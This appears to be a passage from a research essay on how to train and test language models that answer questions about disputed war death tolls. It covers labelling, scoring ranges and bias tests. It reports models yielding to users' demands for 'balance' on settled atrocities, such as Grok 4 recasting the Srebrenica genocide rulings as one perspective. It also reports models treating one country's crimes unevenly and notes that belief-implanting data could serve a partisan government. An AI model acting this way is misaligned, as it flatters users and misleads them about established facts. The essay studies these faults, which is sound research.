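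*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers began each training document with labels for its type of content, language, subject area and source. They did this for efficiency, since labels make the text that follows easier to predict.

Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to testing conflicting claims. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether a model changed its answer when they changed the country. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on labelled news changed its answer correctly in 24.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 21.4 per cent for one trained on the same news without labels. The labels helped slightly, even though both models were told the country when they answered.

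The correct name for a census agency depends on the country, but a massacre has only one true death toll. A model that learns to match its answers to the country may give each side the figure its own press printed, which is the fault auditors found when they asked about airstrikes in two languages. To avoid this, a label should name the origin of the claim, not just the website or country. For example, a page that repeats the press release should be labelled "health ministry, 3 May, reprinted by a news site". The developer should also include text that compares the claims, so that the model learns that the two figures describe the same event.

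### Filter the text or label it

Filtering means removing text before training. The case for it is clearest when someone has proved a record false, for instance by showing that a person listed as dead is alive. Removing that record loses only evidence about the source's honesty, which the developer can keep in a note.

Removing whole sources is much harder to justify, because it discards their admissions against their own interest and leaves copies of their text on other sites. Removing a troublesome topic to avoid controversy is worse, because it would discard much of the evidence. According to *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), web text categorized as "sensitive subjects" consists mostly of news articles, probably including reports on wars and protests.

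Automatic filters depend on labels that are often wrong. When *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) deliberately added errors to the labels, filtering became substantially worse, although the paper also describes ways to get good filters from weak classifiers. Many developers use a program that scores pages for "quality", but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) questions whether such scores measure a sound notion of quality. Good writing is also not the same as honest reporting, since a ministry can hire an editor and a father who posts about his son's death may write badly.

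Two papers also offer a general argument against heavy filtering. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that a variety of sources mattered more than quality or quantity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, large models did best with no filter at all. That result is reassuring about irrelevant or noisy text, which made up most of the paper's "poor" data, but a government's account of a war is relevant, consistent and repeated. Consistency and repetition are the properties that made models believe false facts in *Believe It or Not*.

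Labelling keeps the text and adds information. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained on all the documents, each with a quality label, did better than models trained only on the best documents with the same labels. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) similarly found that adding a marker, much like a website's name, to useful text reduced the harm from junk. The models identified which marked text to learn from without being told. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" text there meant text that covered the same subjects often, and in a war the most frequent account may be the least honest.

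A label also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail in each. The models made more mistakes than they had with artificial documents, where a forum post looked nothing like an encyclopedia entry. Both tests included the web addresses, so the models had probably relied partly on style.

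### Add documents that explain the dispute

The developer can also write new documents. One on the Iranian protests of January 2026 might give the government's total, its list of names and the rights groups' longer lists, each with its date. It would also include possible reasons for the differences and the facts both sides accept. Few web pages combine all of this. A model trained on such documents could learn to include the dispute in its answers, which it could not learn from any weighting of the existing pages.

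Even a small amount of this training data has a strong effect, as the experiment with scripted Chinese news showed. *Believe It or Not* suggests that such documents are more effective when they agree with one another and state the point plainly. But that advice comes from experiments with false facts, so the technique would work just as well for a developer who had misunderstood the dispute, or for a government that wanted to settle it in its own favour.

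Tagging disputed claims in training data might keep a model from believing them too firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models on documents tied to a tag, so that the model should believe a fact only when the tag is present. The resulting belief was stronger than one produced by a simple instruction, but it gave way when a user argued. Ordinary training without tags produced firmer belief. The comparison is uneven, because the tagged method used 200 to 500 documents for each fact and the ordinary method used 10,000. If the difference is real, tags would suit a contested death toll, which a model should believe only tentatively, better than one that a court has established.

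Documents added to the training data also go out of date. Each needs a date and a list of the records behind it, so that the developer can replace it when a new count appears. For figures that change every month, it is better to have the model retrieve the current numbers and to use the training documents to explain how to compare them.

### Who decides which source is reliable

Each of these choices gives someone power over the record. Whoever filters the data decides what the model never sees, and whoever writes the explanatory documents decides how it understands the rest. Labelling by origin requires the fewest judgments about who is right, because both sides can usually agree that a ministry issued a statement even when they disagree about whether it is true. I would therefore remove only proven fabrications and plain copies, label the rest by origin and date, and add explanatory documents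 for the disputes users ask about most. I would give evidence extra weight last, and only where the answer stayed the same under several different weightings in small models.

Outsiders can't easily check what a company has done with its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) sets out criteria for disclosing training data, including the share of documents in each language and the main subject areas. Those figures could show that a model was trained on hardly any Kurdish text, but not that its developer had given an army's statements ten times the weight of a survey. The developer would also have to publish the weight it gave each source, the descriptions of the sources, and the reasons for any exclusions.

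A developer that sells to a defence ministry is also an interested party. It could let organisations from each side of a war challenge its descriptions before training begins, and publish their objections with its replies. It should also decide how to weight the records before seeing how the weights change the model's answers, a safeguard similar to the partial blinding in the Peru study.

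## Write and score answers when the true figure is disputed

Training can teach a model that a death toll is disputed, but users see only its answers. So the developer has to decide what a good answer contains and how to score one when nobody knows the true figure.

### What a good answer contains

A good answer gives the number of documented deaths, a best estimate with a range, and the date these figures apply to. It identifies who counted the deaths and how, and it separates what the parties agree on from what they dispute.

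Take an invented war in which the rebels run the health ministry. The ministry has published the names of 48,000 dead. Outside researchers who checked a sample think that up to 6 per cent of the entries could be false, which still leaves about 45,000 deaths. An estimate from overlapping lists puts the total at 65,000, and a household survey puts it at 75,000. The army accepts that tens of thousands died but says that 30,000 of them were fighters, and it has published no evidence for this. If a user asks how many people had died by the end of last year, a poor answer would be:

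> Estimates vary widely. The rebel-run health ministry claims 48,000 deaths, but the army disputes its account and says most of the dead were fighters. Both sides have an interest in the numbers, so the true toll may never be known.

A better one would be:

> Probably about 65,000 people had died by 31 December, with a 90 per cent range of 45,000 to 80,000. The rebel-run health ministry has published 48,000 names, and outside researchers think at most 6 per cent are false. The list misses many deaths. One study estimates 65,000 deaths in all and another 75,000. The army agrees that tens of thousands died and says 30,000 were fighters, but it has published no evidence for that figure. The ministry's list doesn't record who was fighting either, so the number of civilians killed is much less certain than the total.

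The poor answer gives the same weight to a list of names and an unsupported statement, though many readers would find the answer fair. It also turns a dispute about how many of the dead were fighters into doubt about how many people died, and it leaves out both studies. "May never be known" implies that almost any number is possible, but the evidence rules out both 10,000 and 500,000.

The model's range should usually be wider than the one published with any single study, because the published range, like the Gaza survey's, covers only sampling error. If the only evidence is two claimed totals, the model should give both and attribute each to whoever issued it, without inventing a best estimate between them.

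Without correction, models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that when several models were asked for ranges that should contain the answer to a numerical question 99 per cent of the time, the ranges contained it 65 per cent of the time. The team could correct this by adjusting the ranges afterwards. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest. Disputed death tolls are hard questions, so a developer should check how often a model's 90 per cent ranges contain tolls that investigators have since established.

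### Score a range without one correct number

Forecasters score ranges with the interval score, which adds a penalty for missing the truth to the width of the range:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the truth to the nearest end of the range

The penalty applies only when the truth lies outside the range. α is the chance of that happening, so it is 0.1 for a 90 per cent range, and each unit of distance between the truth and the range adds 20 points to the score. A lower score is better.

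The formula needs a known true value, which a disputed toll lacks, but a tester can list several possible values, score the range against each and average the results. In the invented war, the toll could be 50,000 if the ministry's list is nearly complete, 65,000 if the estimate from overlapping lists is right, or 75,000 if the survey is right. The table weights all three equally and shows everything in thousands.

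| Model's range | Score if the truth is 50 | If it is 65 | If it is 75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 80 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 55 to 80 | 125 | 25 | 25 | 58 |
| 48 to 50 | 2 | 302 | 502 | 269 |

The narrow range scores best if the ministry's list is nearly complete and very badly otherwise. A very wide range also scores poorly, since 0 to 200 would score 200. The best possible range here is 50 to 75, which scores 25.

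Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this score is "proper", meaning that forecasters have no incentive to report anything but what they believe. Averaging scores preserves that property. But the question has to specify the level of confidence. For a 50 per cent range, each unit of distance outside the range adds only 4 points, and 55 to 80 would beat 45 to 80, scoring about 32 against 35 (lower is better).

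Researchers already use the interval score for forecasts of war deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, describe a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict. The interval score for 90 per cent ranges was a secondary measure. One weakness of the score is that when tolls differ greatly in size, a few huge misses can dominate the average. A simple method that forecast each country's latest monthly toll to continue averaged 173 points in 2019 and 13,523 in 2023.

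Scoring the logarithms of the tolls would fix this, because an error by a factor of two would then count the same for a village as for a whole war. Hegre and colleagues kept the plain numbers, partly because 87 per cent of their country-months had no deaths and zero has no logarithm. Zeros are seldom a problem for questions about attacks known to have killed people.

### The weights carry the dispute into the test

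Giving the three possible truths equal weight is itself a judgement. Other weights produce different winners:

| Weights on 50, 65 and 75 | 45 to 80 | 55 to 80 | 48 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | **35** | 58 | 269 |
| 5%, 45% and 50% | 35 | **30** | 387 |
| 94%, 3% and 3% | 35 | 119 | **26** |

A tester who trusts the ministry's list almost completely would reward the model that repeats it, while one who trusts the two studies would reward the model that ignores the low figure. People who disagree about the war will therefore also disagree about the weights, so testers should publish the weights and show the results under several sets of them.

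A tester can't avoid choosing weights by asking the model to leave them open. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers a forecaster who holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It proves that a scoring rule for such forecasts can be proper only if it gives every forecast the same score, which would make it useless as a test.

Experts can judge how much weight each possible figure should get. In *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), Vesco, Randahl and colleagues asked 13 UCDP coders how far the true toll of an event might be from the recorded one. The coders answered separately so that their differences would show. For an event recorded as 13 deaths, one coder put 64 per cent on exactly 13, about 15 per cent on fewer and just over 21 per cent on more. On average, the coders thought the true toll was about double the recorded one for events recorded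 as one death, and about 30 per cent higher for events recorded as 100. The team published software that turns any UCDP figure into a range of possible tolls with a weight for each.

These weights are a reasonable starting point, but the coders all learned the same rules at the same organisation. The software uses only the number of deaths and the type of violence, so it gives the same weights whether the number came from the army that carried out the attack or from a reporter who counted the bodies. A tester would have to adjust the weights for the source.

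The list of possible true figures needs as much care as the weights. Vesco and colleagues note that published estimates of deaths in the Bosnian war run from about 25,000 to 329,000. If a test included every published number, a party could widen the range by publishing an extreme one.

### What goes wrong with a single dataset as the answer key

Many testers avoid choosing weights by treating one organisation's records as the truth. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked six models to classify 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, for instance as battles or violence against civilians. They scored the answers against the labels assigned by ACLED, whose count for Sudan in 2025 was much lower than UCDP's. The two models that had further training on 81,104 of ACLED's African events matched its labels in 94 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with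 62 to 79 per cent for the four general models.

The general models sometimes erred mostly in one direction. By ACLED's labels, Gemma 3 4B mistook 18 per cent of the battles in Cameroon for violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. The two specialised models erred about equally in both directions.

Training on ACLED clearly brings a model's labels closer to ACLED's, but the test can't show whether ACLED is right. In Nigeria, one of the specialised models labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians about 31 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi call this a bias in the model. But the sample had 500 events of each kind, and the model's labels differed from ACLED's on only 28 of the 1,000, so ACLED's own labels must have a gap of at least 25 points.

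That gap could mean that soldiers attacked civilians less often than other groups did. It could also mean that ACLED's sources reported soldiers' attacks less often, or described them as battles. A test scored against ACLED can't separate these explanations, and a model that corrected a real bias in ACLED's records would score lower for doing so.

The same problem affects tests of fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models on how well they reproduced the verdicts of the American site PolitiFact. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised a standard accuracy measure by 233 per cent on average. The summaries included the verdicts, so much of the gain may come from models simply repeating them.

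Errors in the answer key can also change which model ranks first, as *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains for forecasts in general. A tester with two datasets should score every model against both. If the ranking changes, the test has measured which dataset each model's answers match more closely.

### Tests that need no true figure

A tester can find some faults without an answer key. The tester changes one thing that should either leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way, then compares the answers.

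| Change | What a sound model does |
|---|---|
| Ask in the other side's language, as Steinert and Kazenwadel did | Gives the same toll |
| Exchange the parties' names in an invented case | Gives the same toll and blames whichever party the evidence now points to |
| Add nine copies of one claim | Gives the same toll |
| Attribute a claim to a different source | Changes its answer only if the new source had different access or interests |

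A model that always ignored who made a report would fail the last test. A model should give more weight to a report that an army killed 40 civilians if the army itself made the report, because that is an admission against interest.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the name-swapping tests described here. It uses 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, such as an unlawful attack, all set in the future so that they can't match real events. Seven open models answered questions about each scenario twice, with the two countries' roles swapped the second time. Depending on the question, the models had to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target.

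Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers. It gave 0 to 3 points for each of five kinds of difference: loaded wording, seriousness of the harm, depth of the arguments, legal standards, and assignment of responsibility. A pair of answers could score from 0, for equal treatment, to 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers used invented countries and pairs such as France and Germany, which have had no recent conflict, as controls. All seven models treated rivals less evenly than the control pairs, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The researchers also tested rewording only the opening sentence while keeping the countries the same, which produced some differences too. Swapping rival countries produced a difference 1.24 points larger than rewording did, compared with 0.57 points larger for the control countries.

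Some of the unequal treatment came from models that discussed a crime by one country but not the same crime by the other. In 22 per cent of the pairs involving rivals, Qwen3.5-122B, from China, rejected the scenario as false for only one country. Without such pairs, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Testers should report refusals separately, because a model that never answers would look perfectly fair.

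The judge could have been biased about countries, so the researchers also hid the names from it. Its scores hardly changed. Two people who scored 50 pairs agreed with each other more closely than with the judge, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the score of any single pair.

When a test names real countries, a model can also use facts about them, and it may reasonably rate some attacks as less plausible than others. For death tolls, a tester could invent both parties and supply all the evidence, including who issued each figure. It would then be unjustified for the model to give a higher toll when the "Republic" bombs the "Federation" than when the roles are reversed.

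Such tests also need enough cases. Muki and Owolabi report that adding "violating human rights" changed 67 per cent of the models' labels in Cameroon, but that was four of six labels. Their result for Nigeria is much firmer. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21 per cent of 114 labels there, compared with 4 per cent for neutral edits. Those changes may not be errors, because an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. A good test therefore changes only words that carry no information about the answer.

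### Check whether an answer admits the conflict

A model can give the same answer in every language and still hide the fact that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each claim against every document the model used. A document can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. The researchers calculate two numbers:

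conflict count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ all claims

conflict ratio = average of contradicting ÷ (supporting + contradicting) documents for each claim

A lower score is better on both measures. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim, so a sentence that covers both positions can avoid a penalty.

The underlying check, which tests whether a claim has evidence on both sides, was right for 93 per cent of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 came from mistakes in the answer key. They then asked three models to write short reports from documents that disagreed. Just over half of the claims in the reports had evidence against them. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts barely helped, and detailed instructions made one of the three slightly worse.

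The researchers suspect that the measure is partly to blame. A good answer about a disputed toll has to attribute each figure to its source, such as one to the ministry and another to the survey. The program may split such an answer into two unattributed claims and penalise both. "Estimates run from 50,000 to 75,000" would score better, although it tells the user less.

Giving every document equal weight is a more serious problem. Suppose a search finds ten copies of a press release with a toll of 50,000 and one survey with a toll of 75,000. An answer that states 50,000 without qualification has a conflict ratio of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, while one that states 75,000 the same way has a ratio of 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. The model would score better by repeating the figure with more copies. Grouping documents by origin first would give both answers a ratio of 0.5.

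ConflictScore therefore seems more useful for finding unacknowledged disputes than for ranking models. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of its answers conflicted with its sources, it corrected 74 per cent of the wrong answers and made only 3 per cent of the right ones wrong. The questions were multiple-choice, covered common misconceptions and had an answer key. Another model changed a right answer to a wrong one by following a misleading majority of documents.

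### When balance is false

Rewarding answers that mention both sides can produce false balance, presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested for this and related faults, such as failing to recognise ethnic slurs. He ran 90 three-turn conversations about real conflicts with each of nine configurations (a model with or without extra reasoning). Claude Sonnet 4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure.

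The failure rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for Grok 4. Failures were most common when the user pressed for "balance" or "both sides" on atrocities that courts or strong evidence had already established. Five of the nine configurations failed 80 to 100 per cent of the time under that pressure. The table shows three of those five, along with the one configuration that, according to Kryshtal, did as well under pressure as on the ordinary version.

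| Configuration | All 90 conversations | Ordinary version | User presses for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 13% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 20% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking | 8% | 7% | 7% |

In one conversation, a user preparing a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre asked Grok 4 to remove the word "genocide" from the opening and treat whether the massacre was genocide as an open question. International courts have ruled that it was. Grok 4 changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and presented the rulings as one perspective among others.

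Each percentage measured under pressure appears to come from 15 conversations, so small differences between models mean little, but a rise from 13 to 100 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored two configurations of itself. Kryshtal checked the scoring guide against the blind judgements of two peacebuilding practitioners. He acknowledges that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the models it scores.

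The guide may also count some proper caution as failure. The models did worst on Israel and Palestine and on Russia and Ukraine, where courts have left many questions open and more of the disagreement may be genuine. A good answer can describe a real dispute about one fact without treating settled facts as disputed. For example, an answer about Srebrenica can mention that researchers have debated the exact death toll and still state plainly that courts found it was genocide. The developer can test this by asking every question twice, once with a request for balance added, and checking that the settled facts appear in both answers.

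### Should a court finding settle a test item?

A court hears both sides, examines the evidence under known rules, gives reasons and usually allows an appeal. Few other bodies that rule on atrocities do all of that. A tester who relies on a court's findings doesn't have to decide the question personally. Without a rule like this for treating facts as settled, a party could keep any fact in dispute forever by continuing to deny it.

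But a criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty, and it may never need to establish how many people died. An acquittal means that prosecutors didn't prove their case against that person, not that the killings didn't happen. Governments also control many courts, so a wartime conviction may itself be a claim by an interested party. Even an independent court's judgment may be overturned. A Guatemalan court convicted Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide in May 2013, and the country's Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later on procedural grounds. A test that had marked "convicted of genocide" as the final answer would then have been out of date, even though the statistical evidence about the killings hadn't changed.

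Relying on courts would also give the test a coverage bias, because only crimes that somebody had the power and the will to prosecute would count as settled. Similar crimes by better-protected armies would still be treated as having two sides.

In his guide, Kryshtal treats a question as settled by overwhelming evidence as well as by court rulings. He describes the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar as genocide, citing the US State Department and a UN fact-finding mission, but notes that the case was still before the International Court of Justice. The UN's evidence is strong, but a test should not label a government's declaration as a court ruling.

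A reasonable rule is to treat a court's finding as settling exactly what the court decided, provided that the court was independent of the parties and the appeals are over. The test item should record the court, the date and the wording of the finding. An answer may mention who rejects the finding, but it loses marks if it presents the matter as undecided. The tester has to weigh rulings that don't meet these conditions like any other evidence.

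### Blind the people who set the reference ranges

Somebody still has to choose the possible truths, their weights and the findings that count as settled. Anyone who has already seen the models' answers may lean towards values that favour one of them, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer values that flatter its own model. The Peru team's partial blinding suggests a way to limit this:

1. One group collects the evidence and replaces the parties' names with their roles, such as "the army that carried out the attack".
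2. Several outsiders, each working alone, set the possible truths and the weights. They see none of the models' answers.
3. The developer publishes these values before running the test, then scores every model under each outsider's weights.

The parties' roles have to stay, because nobody can recognise an admission against interest without knowing whose interest it was. Hiding the parties' names will not work for famous wars, since any expert would recognise Gaza from the evidence alone, but hiding the models' answers works for every war.

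For lesser-known attacks, the developer can also test the outsiders for bias by giving half of them the evidence with the real names and the other half the same evidence with the names swapped. If the two halves set clearly different ranges, the reference ranges contain the same bias the developer is testing the models for.
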